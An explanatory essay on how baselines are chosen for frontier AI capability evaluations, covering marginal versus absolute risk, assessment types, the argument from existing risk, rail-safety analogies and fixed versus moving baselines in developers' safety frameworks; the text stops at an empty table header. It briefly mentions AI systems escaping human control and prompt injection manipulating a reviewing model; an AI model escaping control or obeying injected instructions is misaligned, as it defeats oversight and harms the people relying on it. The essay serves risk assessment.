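# Setting baselines for AI capability evaluations when a field already carries unmitigated risk

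## What capability evaluations compare, and why the baseline matters

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or can help a person do. Developers and outside testers run these evaluations on the most advanced general-purpose models, usually called frontier models, to find out whether a model could contribute to severe harm. Most of the testing concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that carry out AI research themselves. Some evaluations are exam-style questions that a computer can mark. Others are trials in which people attempt realistic tasks with and without the model's help.

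A test score means little without a baseline, which is the performance or level of risk with which evaluators compare a model's result. The choice of baseline can determine what a test appears to show. A score of 60% on a set of hard virology questions would look alarming if practising virologists averaged 30%, but much less so if students with a search engine averaged 65%. If an earlier model scored 59% and the public has had it for a year, the developer learns mainly that the new model is about as able as one people already use.

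### Safety frameworks and the if-then rule

Developers use safety frameworks to decide how to act on test results. These frameworks are published policies on thresholds, tests and safeguards for severe risks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Eleven more companies have since adopted similar policies, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The research organisation METR compared twelve of the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop.

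Under the rule, if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place before training it further or releasing it. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by one of the people who worked out the idea with METR in 2023, explains the motive. A company that has publicly called X unsafe without Y will, with luck, work hard to have Y ready, if only because falling short would be embarrassing. Setting the trigger beforehand also helps developers avoid paying for safeguards too early or introducing them too late, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under its members' frameworks, once a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer typically judges whether the risk that remains after safeguards is low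 enough for release or further training.

OpenAI went through this sequence in the summer of 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches a "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turning them into working attacks, all without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out this level for Astra, an unreleased model. On that basis, OpenAI began to move the work into isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and paused internal activities that fell short of the new security requirements. On 1 September, three and a half weeks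 after announcing these safeguards, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded from further testing that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first to do so.

Safeguards of this kind are expensive, so developers have an interest in where a threshold lies and what their tests compare. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% and reported that the company was rewriting its safety framework.

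The "then" half also varies in how firmly it binds a company. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, still pairs capability thresholds with mitigations, but it now divides the mitigations into two sets. Anthropic plans to carry out the first set whatever its competitors do. It recommends the second, more ambitious set to the whole industry and does not promise to follow it alone.

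### Capability, risk and marginal risk

Evaluations measure capability, but developers want to limit risk, and one can change without the other. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and treat capability as an imperfect proxy for it. Risk depends partly on what a model knows about toxins, for example, but also on how many people would want to misuse that knowledge, how competent they are, and how well prepared society is. *CENTRY* (2026) takes much the same view, formally defining risk as the expected harm from a system's behaviour over a set period, which is roughly the probability of each harmful outcome times the damage it would do, added up over all outcomes. On this definition, a model has no fixed amount of risk, because the sum changes with the conditions in which people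 deploy it.

Other industries often set limits on risk directly. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Frontier AI has no comparable record of past failures for estimating such a probability, and Koessler and colleagues consider current risk estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for a release decision. They advise developers to state how much risk would be too much, work out which capabilities would raise risk above that level, and then rely mainly on tests for those capabilities.

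Absolute risk and marginal risk are easy to confuse. Absolute risk is the total risk that exists once the model is in use. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds relative to a stated baseline, so it is undefined without one.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a model stays within a developer's risk limit. Suppose, as an invented example, that some kind of attack would kill 10,000 people, and that its chance of happening in any given year would be 1.0% in a world without modern AI. Models already on the market have raised that chance to 1.5%, and a new model would raise it to 1.6%. With the new model in use, the absolute risk is 1.6% a year, or 160 expected deaths. The marginal risk relative to the models already on the market is 0.1 percentage points, or 10 expected deaths. Relative to the world without modern AI, it is 0.6 points, or 60 expected deaths, because that figure includes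 the risk added by earlier models. If the developer's limit is an increase of half a point, the new model passes only when the baseline includes the models already on the market.

Real baselines are rough estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines the baseline as the risk without any use of large language models. The researchers estimate it from historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement, then work out what the models add. They note that the method applies differently to scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control, because there is no earlier rate of such events to use as a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that traditional practice distinguishes the risk before safeguards from the risk that remains after them, whereas many AI organisations have come to rely on marginal risk. These organisations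 do not all measure marginal risk from the same starting point.

A policy can also use both measures. Anthropic's policy requires its periodic risk reports to analyse the absolute risk left after safeguards. The company commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its contribution to the total is fairly small.

### Three kinds of assessment

Evaluators usually measure performance and compare it with a baseline rather than measuring marginal risk directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) sorts the common methods into three kinds of assessment.

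A relative capability assessment compares a new model with a baseline, which is an earlier model that the developer has already evaluated. The developer runs both on standard tests of skills such as biology knowledge or programming. The new model passes if it proves less capable than a model already judged safe without safeguards. It also passes if it is about as capable as a model that safeguards have made safe, provided the developer applies similar safeguards again. The work takes days because most of the tests run automatically. The result depends on the earlier verdict being sound, and it becomes less reliable as models approach a threshold, where a small gain on a test may correspond to meaningful progress toward a dangerous ability.

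A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model supplies one particular skill whose absence, specialists believe, prevents most people from causing severe harm. The Forum's example for biological weapons is practical laboratory skill. The usual baseline is human expert performance. If a novice with the model still does far worse than an expert on the key tasks, the developer can take that as evidence that the lack of that skill is still an obstacle. This reasoning assumes that risk becomes unacceptable only as capability nears expert level, and that the specialists picked the right obstacle. A model that fails the chosen test might still help an attacker in some way nobody tested. The assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks.

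In a threat simulation assessment, evaluators act out a large part of a harmful scenario with safe substitutes for its dangerous elements. To study misuse by people, they typically divide novices into a group with the model and a control group without it, then compare how often each succeeds. The control group is the baseline. The difference between the groups is the uplift, or how much better people perform with the model than with the stated alternative, such as ordinary online resources. These studies give the most direct evidence of the three types of assessment, but they require so many people and so much money that the Forum doubts they are feasible for every model. They are also unrealistic in a way that is hard to avoid, because participants receive a defined goal and a working laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find alone.

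For a model well behind the frontier, comparison with earlier models is usually enough. If it is not, the developer can look for remaining bottlenecks, then run a simulation if there are none. The Forum presents this order as a conceptual guide, and in practice the assessments often overlap.

### The questions that different baselines answer

Three baselines recur in this work. A human baseline is the measured performance of specified people who do not have the AI under test. Evaluators use it to find out whether a model matches a given level of human skill, or whether people do better with the model than without it. The expert scores in a bottleneck assessment and the control group's scores in a simulation are both human baselines, but evaluators use them to answer different questions, because the first come from experts and the second usually from novices.

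A prior-model baseline is an earlier model's measured performance under comparable test conditions. Evaluators use it to see how much more capable the new model is than one they have already assessed.

The human-AI baseline is the measured performance of people working with AI that was available before the new model. It is used to measure what the new model adds for someone who already has an AI assistant, which increasingly matters in practice. None of the Forum's three assessments includes this comparison automatically. A simulation includes it only if its designers let the control group use the older models.

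*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to compare against an appropriate base case before calling an increase in risk "minimal" or "substantial". Much of the disagreement over testing is about which base case is appropriate.

### The appeal to existing risk

Many of the fields in which evaluators test models were dangerous before models were used in them. Laboratories have accidents, companies ship software with security flaws, and published papers describe hazardous materials. The appeal to existing risk is the argument that risk already tolerated in a field justifies a weaker evaluation of a model used there. A weaker evaluation might mean a quick question set in place of a controlled trial, a more lenient threshold, or less elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and further training that testers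 use to bring out a model's full ability. In this argument, the field's existing risk is evidence that the model's marginal risk is small, and the small marginal risk is a reason to test the model less. The fact that the field is already risky doesn't settle whether that last step is valid.

One form of the argument is that people in the field already make the same errors or take the same risks. Suppose technicians in a laboratory skip a safety check in one procedure out of twenty, and a model that drafts their instructions omits the check just as often. The laboratory seems no worse off, so a long and expensive study of the model's errors looks hard to justify. Comparisons with human performance are common, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists them among the baselines developers use.

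Another form concerns availability. If anyone can already find the information in a library or obtain an equally good tool, a model that offers the same thing seems to add little. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models whose parameters anyone can download, states that a model that merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk. It still calls for comparing models with existing tools, and observes that most current evaluations don't do this systematically. Similar thinking affects which dangers safety frameworks cover. The Forum considers the frameworks most useful where a model creates heightened marginal risk and is more than an equally effective alternative to existing tools such as search engines.

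The remaining form of the argument is that rivals have already released equally capable systems with weaker protections, so holding one more model to a strict standard would protect nobody. Anthropic argues more fully in its policy that if a careful developer paused while others pressed ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for an argument that the risks of its own systems are relatively lower given the risks other AI systems unavoidably pose. If such an analysis plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. According to the Forum, OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards after a competitor releases a comparable model without comparable protections,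 subject to conditions that include a public acknowledgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found a related provision in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, under which increases in marginal risk relative to competitors can help justify deployment.

These provisions concern safeguards and release decisions. The appeal to existing risk extends the same reasoning to testing. If a rival's model already offers a dangerous capability to anyone who wants it, a developer may see little point in carefully measuring whether its own model does too.

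## Whether existing risk can excuse a weaker evaluation

Written out as an argument, the appeal to existing risk has four premises:

1. People in the field already run a risk of this kind, and society tolerates it.
2. A risk that society tolerates is acceptable.
3. The model adds little to that risk, because most of the harm would happen without it.
4. If a model adds little to an acceptable risk, nobody needs to measure its abilities carefully.

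The argument's conclusion is that a weaker evaluation will do. The first premise is often true. The second rests on a confusion between what people put up with and what they would agree to. The third is true of some models in some fields, but evaluators can find out which ones only by making a careful comparison. The fourth is therefore circular, because the expected result of an evaluation becomes a reason not to carry it out properly.

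### Why a tolerated risk may not be acceptable

Even the claim that a field already runs a certain risk needs more evidence than it usually gets. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for comparing an AI system with the process it would replace. It observes that organisations generally regard an existing process as acceptably safe because it has caused no major failure, or because they have no better alternative. They rarely quantify the risk, and some resist recording how accurate or fair their human reviewers are, even when they could easily do so. A field may therefore claim that it already runs a risk when nobody knows how large that risk is.

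In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr made the classic case for treating tolerated risk as acceptable. He proposed using people's behavior to work out how safe a technology has to be. He assumed that society had arrived, by trial and error, at a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity. Economic data would then show how much risk people accept for a given benefit, a method called revealed preferences. If Starr was right, a field's current risk is good evidence of what people find acceptable there, because they would otherwise have reduced it.

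The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues replied in 1978 by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the existing risk, acceptable risk and benefit of 30 activities and technologies. The members generally thought current risks were too high. Their answers also showed little systematic relationship between an activity's existing risk and its benefit, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that society has balanced the two over time. A relationship appeared only when the researchers adjusted each risk to the level the members would have accepted. The survey also covered qualitative and emotional features of risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), who ran a minimally modified replication, point to these features as an influence on how acceptable people find a risk.

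Seventy-six members of one organisation can't settle how much risk a society should accept, and some of their estimates may have been wrong. But Starr's inference holds only if people accept the risks they live with, and the survey is direct evidence that people can live with a risk and still consider it too high. They may lack the money, information or power to reduce it. If a water company runs an old control system with known security flaws because it can't afford a new one, that doesn't show that its customers accept the danger. Critics who examined Starr's numerical results also found that they depended heavily on his assumptions and his handling of the data.

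Knowingly accepting a 1% chance of an accident doesn't mean accepting a 2% chance. So even where people have agreed to a field's existing risk, the developer still has to find out how much the model would add.

### How much a model can add

The counterfactual reasoning behind the appeal is sound. To work out how much harm an action causes, people should compare what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If a chatbot repeats a paragraph from an encyclopaedia, it would be a mistake to attribute every misuse of that paragraph to the chatbot. For deliberate misuse, the comparison comes down to a short formula:

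Added harm = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × share of successes that defences do not stop × severity

Suppose people attempt some kind of attack 20 times a year, and a model raises their success rate from 1% to 2%. Without defences, the model adds 0.2 successes a year (20 × 0.01), or one every five years. Defences that stop 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed reduce this to 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. If each success does the same damage, a capability that the evaluation misses does ten times as much damage, on average, when there are no defences.

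The model does ten times as much harm in the undefended field as in the defended one. The appeal to existing risk would lead a developer to expect the model to matter less in the undefended field, because that field already suffered 0.2 successful attacks a year before the model arrived, compared with 0.02 in the defended one.

Existing risk may be high because many people are trying to cause harm, because defences are poor, or because each success is very destructive. In the formula, each of these conditions multiplies whatever the model contributes. High existing risk supports the case for a weaker evaluation only when it is high because people already succeed so often without the model that the model can't help them much.

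In extreme cases, that support can be decisive. If 99% of attempts already succeed, even a perfect model can add only one percentage point. With 20 attempts a year and no defences, that is at most 0.2 extra successes a year. This is small compared with the 19.8 that would happen anyway, but it is as much added harm as a rise from 1% to 2%. If 99.9% already succeed, the maximum falls to 0.02. Evaluators can calculate these limits without testing the model, and in such a field a light evaluation of its effect on success rates would be reasonable. But they need a good measurement of how often people succeed without the model. Showing that the relevant information is online isn't enough, because someone who has found a document may still fail at any later step.

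The formula also holds the number of attempts, the defences and the severity fixed, but a model may change all of them. Suppose 99% of attempts succeed with or without the model, but the model makes the work so easy that attempts double from 20 to 40 a year. Successful attacks then rise from about 20 a year to about 40. A model might also help attackers get past defences or pick more damaging targets. Evaluators who record only the success rate will miss these effects.

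A weak test can also easily miss a change in the success rate. If the model raises the rate from 1% to 2%, evaluators running 50 attempts in each group would expect an average of half a success without the model and one with it. Chance alone would often produce a gap that small, so a quick test that finds no difference is poor evidence that the model adds nothing. A standard statistical calculation shows that evaluators would need about 2,300 attempts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Hardly anyone can run a trial that large, so evaluators usually measure easier intermediate steps.

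### Methods that start from the existing risk

Several established methods judge a new technology by comparing it with what people already use. If existing risk were a good reason to measure less, these methods are where we would most expect to see it used.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a six-step framework for assessing models whose parameters anyone can download. Analysts first describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. They then establish how much risk exists without open models and how society already defends against it. Only then do they look for evidence of marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add. Finally, they consider how easily people could defend against the new risk, and state all uncertainties and assumptions.

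Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They concluded that these six could not by themselves demonstrate an increase in risk, but did not conclude that the studies were flawed. The gaps also do not show that there was no increase. Overall, they judged that existing work could not adequately characterise the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, and they called for more empirical research.

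They also worked through two cases, both in fields with a long history of harm. The first was the automated search for software flaws. They rated the marginal risk low because attackers had used tools for this long before language models, defenders could use the same tools, and there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. The second was the creation of sexual images of people without their consent. People had done this with Photoshop for years, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. The researchers still judged the marginal risk considerable, because open image models could be adapted to depict a particular person, and non-experts found the adapted models much easier to use than Photoshop. Since both fields were already harmful, existing harm alone could not have been used to predict that the ratings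 would differ.

The February 2024 verdict on software flaws also relied on assumptions that are now dated. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. By September 2026, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The 2024 verdict concerned only open models, but a developer who still used it to justify a light test of a new model's hacking ability would have been relying on outdated evidence.

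*MARIA* comes closer to an evaluation that takes few resources, because evaluators can use it without knowing the correct answers, which are often unavailable. For example, nobody can know whether a defendant kept in jail would have committed a crime if released. Chen and colleagues divide marginal risk into safety, security, fairness, privacy and other concerns. Since they can't observe these risks directly, they compare the two systems' outputs. They look at how consistent each system is, how well it performs its task, and how it fares against the other in structured games with automatic scoring.

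Their case study concerned an organisation in which two people score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria. If the weighted totals differ by more than a set amount, such as one point, a third person reviews the application. The proposal was to replace one of the first two reviewers with a language model. The researchers re-scored every application ten times and tried reworded and reordered versions. People and the model each scored consistently but at systematically different levels, and a person and the model generally agreed less than two people did. Using the model changed how often a third review was needed, and there were signs of a mild shift in favour of large vendors. It also introduced a new risk of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document to manipulate the model's output. The organisation could not have learned any of this from knowing that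 human reviewers also make mistakes.

The method has limits for dangerous capabilities. Chen and colleagues assume that the human process carries a tolerable risk and that the AI system adds no new kind of risk serious enough to overwhelm existing safeguards. The second assumption is in doubt when testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Consistency can also mislead, because a model that left the same safety check out of every laboratory procedure would be consistent but unsafe.

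French transport law requires a new tram, metro or railway to be, overall, at least as safe as an equivalent system already in use (Boucault, 2018, *Mixing Mainline and Urban Systems*). The rule is known as GAME, from the French for "globally at least equivalent". It seems at first to let past practice set the standard, much as the appeal to existing risk does.

The details are much stricter. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from STRMTG, the French safety authority for urban guided transport, quotes a decree that requires the comparison to account for advances in good practice and for experience with existing systems. An operator therefore can't simply match an old accident rate. STRMTG also doesn't let operators claim credit for passengers whom a new tram line draws away from more dangerous roads, because this would inevitably lower safety standards. Nor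 does it let them offset a higher risk of derailments, collisions or fires with a lower risk of hitting pedestrians.

A rail safety regulation of the European Union (2013) sets conditions for the system used as the reference. It must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. Its functions and its operating and environmental conditions must also be similar to those of the new system. If the reference system meets these conditions, the company need not separately estimate the risks it covers. But if the new system differs from the reference, the company must demonstrate that the new one is at least as safe, or add safety measures.

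A field with unmitigated risk would fail these conditions. Nobody has shown it to be acceptably safe, and a regulator might well refuse its current practices if someone proposed them as a new system. Under the transport rule, a system with no suitable precedent needs more analysis. STRMTG's *Technical Guide for “GAME” demonstration for ARTS*, which covers automated road transport, sets out a detailed risk analysis for innovative systems with neither an applicable technical standard nor an acceptable reference system. Many frontier models also lack both a standard and a reference system.

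### When the harm would happen anyway

A critic of marginal-risk reasoning imagines a laboratory that runs risky experiments on pathogens, with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. The laboratory then learns that another one is just as careless. Few people would think this discovery made the first laboratory's conduct acceptable.

The arithmetic supports that reaction. Over a year, one such laboratory has about an 11% chance of causing a pandemic. If there are two and their accidents are independent, the chance that at least one causes a pandemic is about 21%. The second laboratory therefore adds about ten percentage points, nearly as much as it would if it were the only one, because the first laboratory's carelessness made a pandemic only somewhat likely, not inevitable.

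In other cases the harm would happen anyway. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), describes a hypothetical worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, none of which provided protection. Exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can truthfully argue that its precautions would not have saved the worker, who would still have been exposed at the other four mines. Each company's marginal contribution is therefore zero, although together they caused the disease. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each company liable.

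Even here, the excuse depends on what happened at the other mines. If three of the other four had protected the worker, only one other exposure would have remained, and the worker would have stayed healthy without the fifth company's negligence. A company that hasn't checked the other mines can't know whether its own negligence made a difference. The example also shows that a correct marginal figure may be the wrong one to act on. A public health official trying to prevent the disease needs to know the worker's total exposure, which five reports of zero marginal risk wouldn't show.

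A reply to the laboratory example applied similar reasoning to AI. In its scenario, three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone, the first one built determines the outcome, and any such system has only a 10% chance of being safe. The overall chance of catastrophe is then about 89%, compared with about 86% if there were only two developers. The third adds less than three percentage points to a risk that nobody would accept. A developer that looked only at the risk it added would miss almost all of the danger.

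Misuse usually falls somewhere between the laboratory and mining examples. Some safety frameworks include competitor provisions, on the reasoning that protecting one model prevents little if attackers can use another. Williams and colleagues examine this reasoning in their brief. For the harm to stay the same, attackers must know that the other model can help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. An attacker may, for instance, choose the best-known model without realising that a more obscure one is more dangerous.

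The reasoning is even weaker for accidents. If a model sometimes gives harmful medical advice, the number of people harmed depends on how many use it. Another model with the same fault doesn't make the first model's users any safer.

### How strict the safeguard and how good the measurement

How strict a safeguard should be and how good the measurement should be are separate decisions. Even if the existing risk is acceptable and the new model probably adds little, it does not follow that a rough test is enough.

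How strict a safeguard is depends on how much risk people are willing to allow and what it would take to reduce it. The laboratory in the first section, whose technicians skip one safety check in twenty, might reasonably accept a model that does no worse. But the laboratory still has to know the model's error rate to apply that lenient limit. Its measurement may even have to be more precise than under a strict limit, because a 5% error rate is harder to distinguish from 7% than from 50%.

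The value of a good measurement depends on how likely it is to change a decision and how much harm the better decision would prevent. To extend the earlier example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has the capability that raises attackers' success from 1% to 2%, and that each successful attack kills 50 people. If the developer discovers the capability, it can add safeguards that remove the extra harm. A good test would find the capability 80% of the time, and a weak test 40%.

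| | Defences stop 90% of attacks | No defences |
|---|---|---|
| Extra deaths a year if the model has the capability and nobody finds it | 1 | 10 |
| Expected extra deaths a year from choosing the weak test | 0.04 | 0.4 |

Each figure in the last row is the 10% chance that the capability exists, times the 40-point drop in the chance of finding it, times the extra deaths. The weak test saves the developer the same amount of money in both fields, but it leads to ten times as many expected deaths in the field with unmitigated risk. A developer that can afford only a few thorough evaluations should therefore give more weight to fields with poor defences, other things being equal.

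Lighter analysis is still sometimes right. The European Union's rail regulation lets companies stop analysing a hazard whose risk is "broadly acceptable", meaning so small that further safety measures would be unreasonable. The company must record the hazard and justify its judgement so that an independent assessor can check it. Experts must also consider whether all such hazards together stay below a defined share of the overall risk, which limits the build-up of risk through steps that each look small. The exemption depends on evidence that a particular risk is tiny, so a hazard doesn't qualify merely because people are used to it.

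Similarly, an AI developer can rely on a quick comparison with an earlier model only because that model's longer evaluation produced good evidence.

### Double standards, delays and better uses of money

People who accept all this may still object that strict tests hold AI to a double standard, and that society tolerates ordinary human mistakes with little scrutiny while demanding elaborate proof from a new technology. Zeckhauser and Viscusi made a more general complaint of this kind in *Risk Within Reason* (1990), arguing that society overreacts to some risks, including hard-to-estimate ones from frontier technologies, and does too little about familiar ones such as cars and diet.

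The complaint is a reasonable objection to stricter safeguards, because it is hard to see why a model should face a much stricter limit than a person who would cause the same harm equally often. But the case for measuring the model more carefully is stronger. People know something from long experience about how technicians fail, and one technician's bad habits usually affect one workplace. A new model has no such record, and a fault in it can recur wherever people use it. When a risk is hard to estimate, as with the frontier technologies in the complaint, a good evaluation also makes it easier to judge whether people are overreacting. Any remaining unfairness is a reason to measure the human process too, which the comparison requires anyway.

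Testing can also delay benefits, and the loss can decide whether a better test is worthwhile. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't provide a way to weigh a model's benefits against its marginal risk, and that it leaves out the opportunity cost of not releasing the model. Suppose a three-month evaluation delays a medical model that would save two lives a month, at a loss of six lives. In the undefended field above, choosing the good test over the weak one saves 0.4 lives a year, so over one year the delay would lose far more lives than the better test saved. If each attack killed 10,000 people rather than 50, as in the example from the first section, the better test would save 80 lives a year, far more than the six lost to the delay.

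Safety frameworks mainly address harms of the second sort, so concern about delay is a weak reason to test less for them. It is a much better reason to use light tests for minor harms. Developers can also reduce the harm from waiting by giving some users early access, such as a few hospitals in this example, while the longer tests continue.

Money for evaluations might also do more good if it were spent on the existing hazard. The Cato Institute's *Redistributing Risk* makes a related criticism, that regulators consider risks one at a time. The US Congress put one agency in charge of nuclear power and another in charge of pollution from coal, which discouraged both from weighing the risks of energy as a whole. Officials promoted energy conservation without considering indoor pollution, although an unvented heater in a tightly insulated house may well be more dangerous than smoke from a distant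 power plant. An agency that looked only at AI could make the same mistake by spending heavily to measure a model's small contribution to a problem that a cheap repair would largely solve.

In the undefended field, there are 0.4 successful attacks a year with the model in use. Safeguards that completely remove the model's contribution lower the rate from 0.4 to 0.2, while defences that stop 90% of all attacks lower it to 0.04 and also protect people from attackers who never use AI. If a single funder had to choose between the two at equal cost, it should fund the defences.

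Usually, though, the developer pays for the evaluation, while governments, companies or laboratories pay for the defences, so cutting the developer's testing budget doesn't fund repairs to, say, a water company's control system. Good defences may also take years to build, and until they are in place, the model's full contribution to the risk remains. Once they are working and someone has measured how many attacks they stop, the developer will have better grounds for a lighter evaluation.

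## Choosing the date and tools to compare against

To measure what a model adds, evaluators first need a baseline without it. People who lack the newest model still have a library, a search engine and probably last year's chatbot, so evaluators have to choose the baseline's date and the tools people can use in it.

A hypothetical trial shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Novices try to plan a difficult piece of laboratory work, and 20% succeed with the tools of 2021, 26% with the best chatbots of 2023, 40% with the best models on sale today and 44% with the new model. The new model's uplift is therefore 24 percentage points over 2021, 18 over 2023 and 4 over the present. If the developer has set its capability threshold at 20 points of uplift, the new model reaches it only when evaluators compare it with the tools of 2021.

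### A fixed date or a moving one

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline is a fixed comparison with a world before modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it shifts whenever someone releases a more dangerous one. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found that companies did not consistently specify which type they used. A developer that reports "no significant uplift" without naming its baseline could mean that AI has added little to the danger since 2023, or only that its new model is not much more dangerous than those already available.

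The main argument for a fixed baseline is consistency. Evaluators can compare results from different years, and one company's careless release doesn't change what the others have to show. The comparison also captures everything AI has contributed since the chosen date. A government deciding how many vaccines to stockpile needs to know that total, because an attacker can use any model released since then.

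The Frontier Model Forum sees several drawbacks to a fixed standard. It could handicap a developer whose rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards, and companies may not be able to keep to it without industry-wide standards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory kits have become easier to use since 2021, novices today would do better even without a chatbot, and evaluators using 2021 scores would mistakenly attribute that improvement to the model. They can run a new control group instead, but search engines now show its members AI-written answers above the results.

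A fixed baseline also becomes less informative over time. Once models clearly outperform the tools of 2021, every later model will too, and the comparison no longer helps a developer distinguish one release from the next.

The case for a moving baseline is that a developer about to release a model wants to know what the release will change, which depends partly on the models attackers already have. Protection against theft is probably the best example, because a thief gains little by stealing a model no more capable than one anybody can download. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let developers assess security risks relative to openly available models for this purpose. They find it less clear whether the code allows the same comparison for safety risks, such as harmful answers to users.

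A moving baseline leaves out whatever earlier models added. In the invented trial, AI has more than doubled the novices' success rate since 2021, yet the developer of the newest model reports an uplift of 4 points.

Evaluators who use a fixed baseline need to write down the month, the list of tools, and how freely people may use them, because a year alone is too imprecise. A "pre-AI" baseline set in 2023 already includes a capable chatbot, GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. A 2021 baseline leaves out ChatGPT but not all the AI that biologists use. DeepMind published the code of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, in July 2021, so whether the baseline includes it depends on the month.

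### What developers' frameworks specify

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses fixed baseline dates for two thresholds. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For AI self-improvement, it compares its researchers with the same researchers in 2024. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is like giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Many programmers already used AI coding tools in 2024, so this baseline is closer to working with early AI than to working without AI.

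Anthropic has moved away from fixed dates but has not dropped them entirely. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described the company as using a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before accounting for safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) mentions 2023 in a footnote to the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches that threshold if a well-funded team could use it for work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. In the footnote, one example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold for known weapons covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, but it names no date, so a developer could judge the same model a significant help compared with the tools of 2023 but not with those of last month.

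For automated AI research, Anthropic replaced its dates with a baseline that nobody can observe directly. According to Anthropic's version history, the February 2026 policy described AI compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Version 3.4 requires a pace double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling.

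Anthropic illustrates the doubling with "effective scaleup", which combines growth in computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency. If the baseline is a ninefold scaleup in a year, twice that rate is 81-fold, because two years at the baseline rate would multiply 9 by 9. Requiring a model to pass both comparisons can change the result. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed to threefold a year, and AI assistance has brought it back to ninefold. That is twice the rate expected without AI, since 3 times 3 is 9, but it only equals the fastest earlier rate, so the model doesn't reach the threshold. Anthropic defends this result by arguing that such a trend might well continue steadily, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration.

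The unobservable baseline caused difficulty within months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Outside reviewers at METR then read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). A 2% error in the estimated baseline would be enough to put that above the threshold of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected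 to build rather than by its current ones.

The other large developers mostly compare a model with whatever is available at the time. The table shows each developer's position in the framework versions listed.

| Developer and version | What the developer compares the model with | Type of baseline |
|---|---|---|
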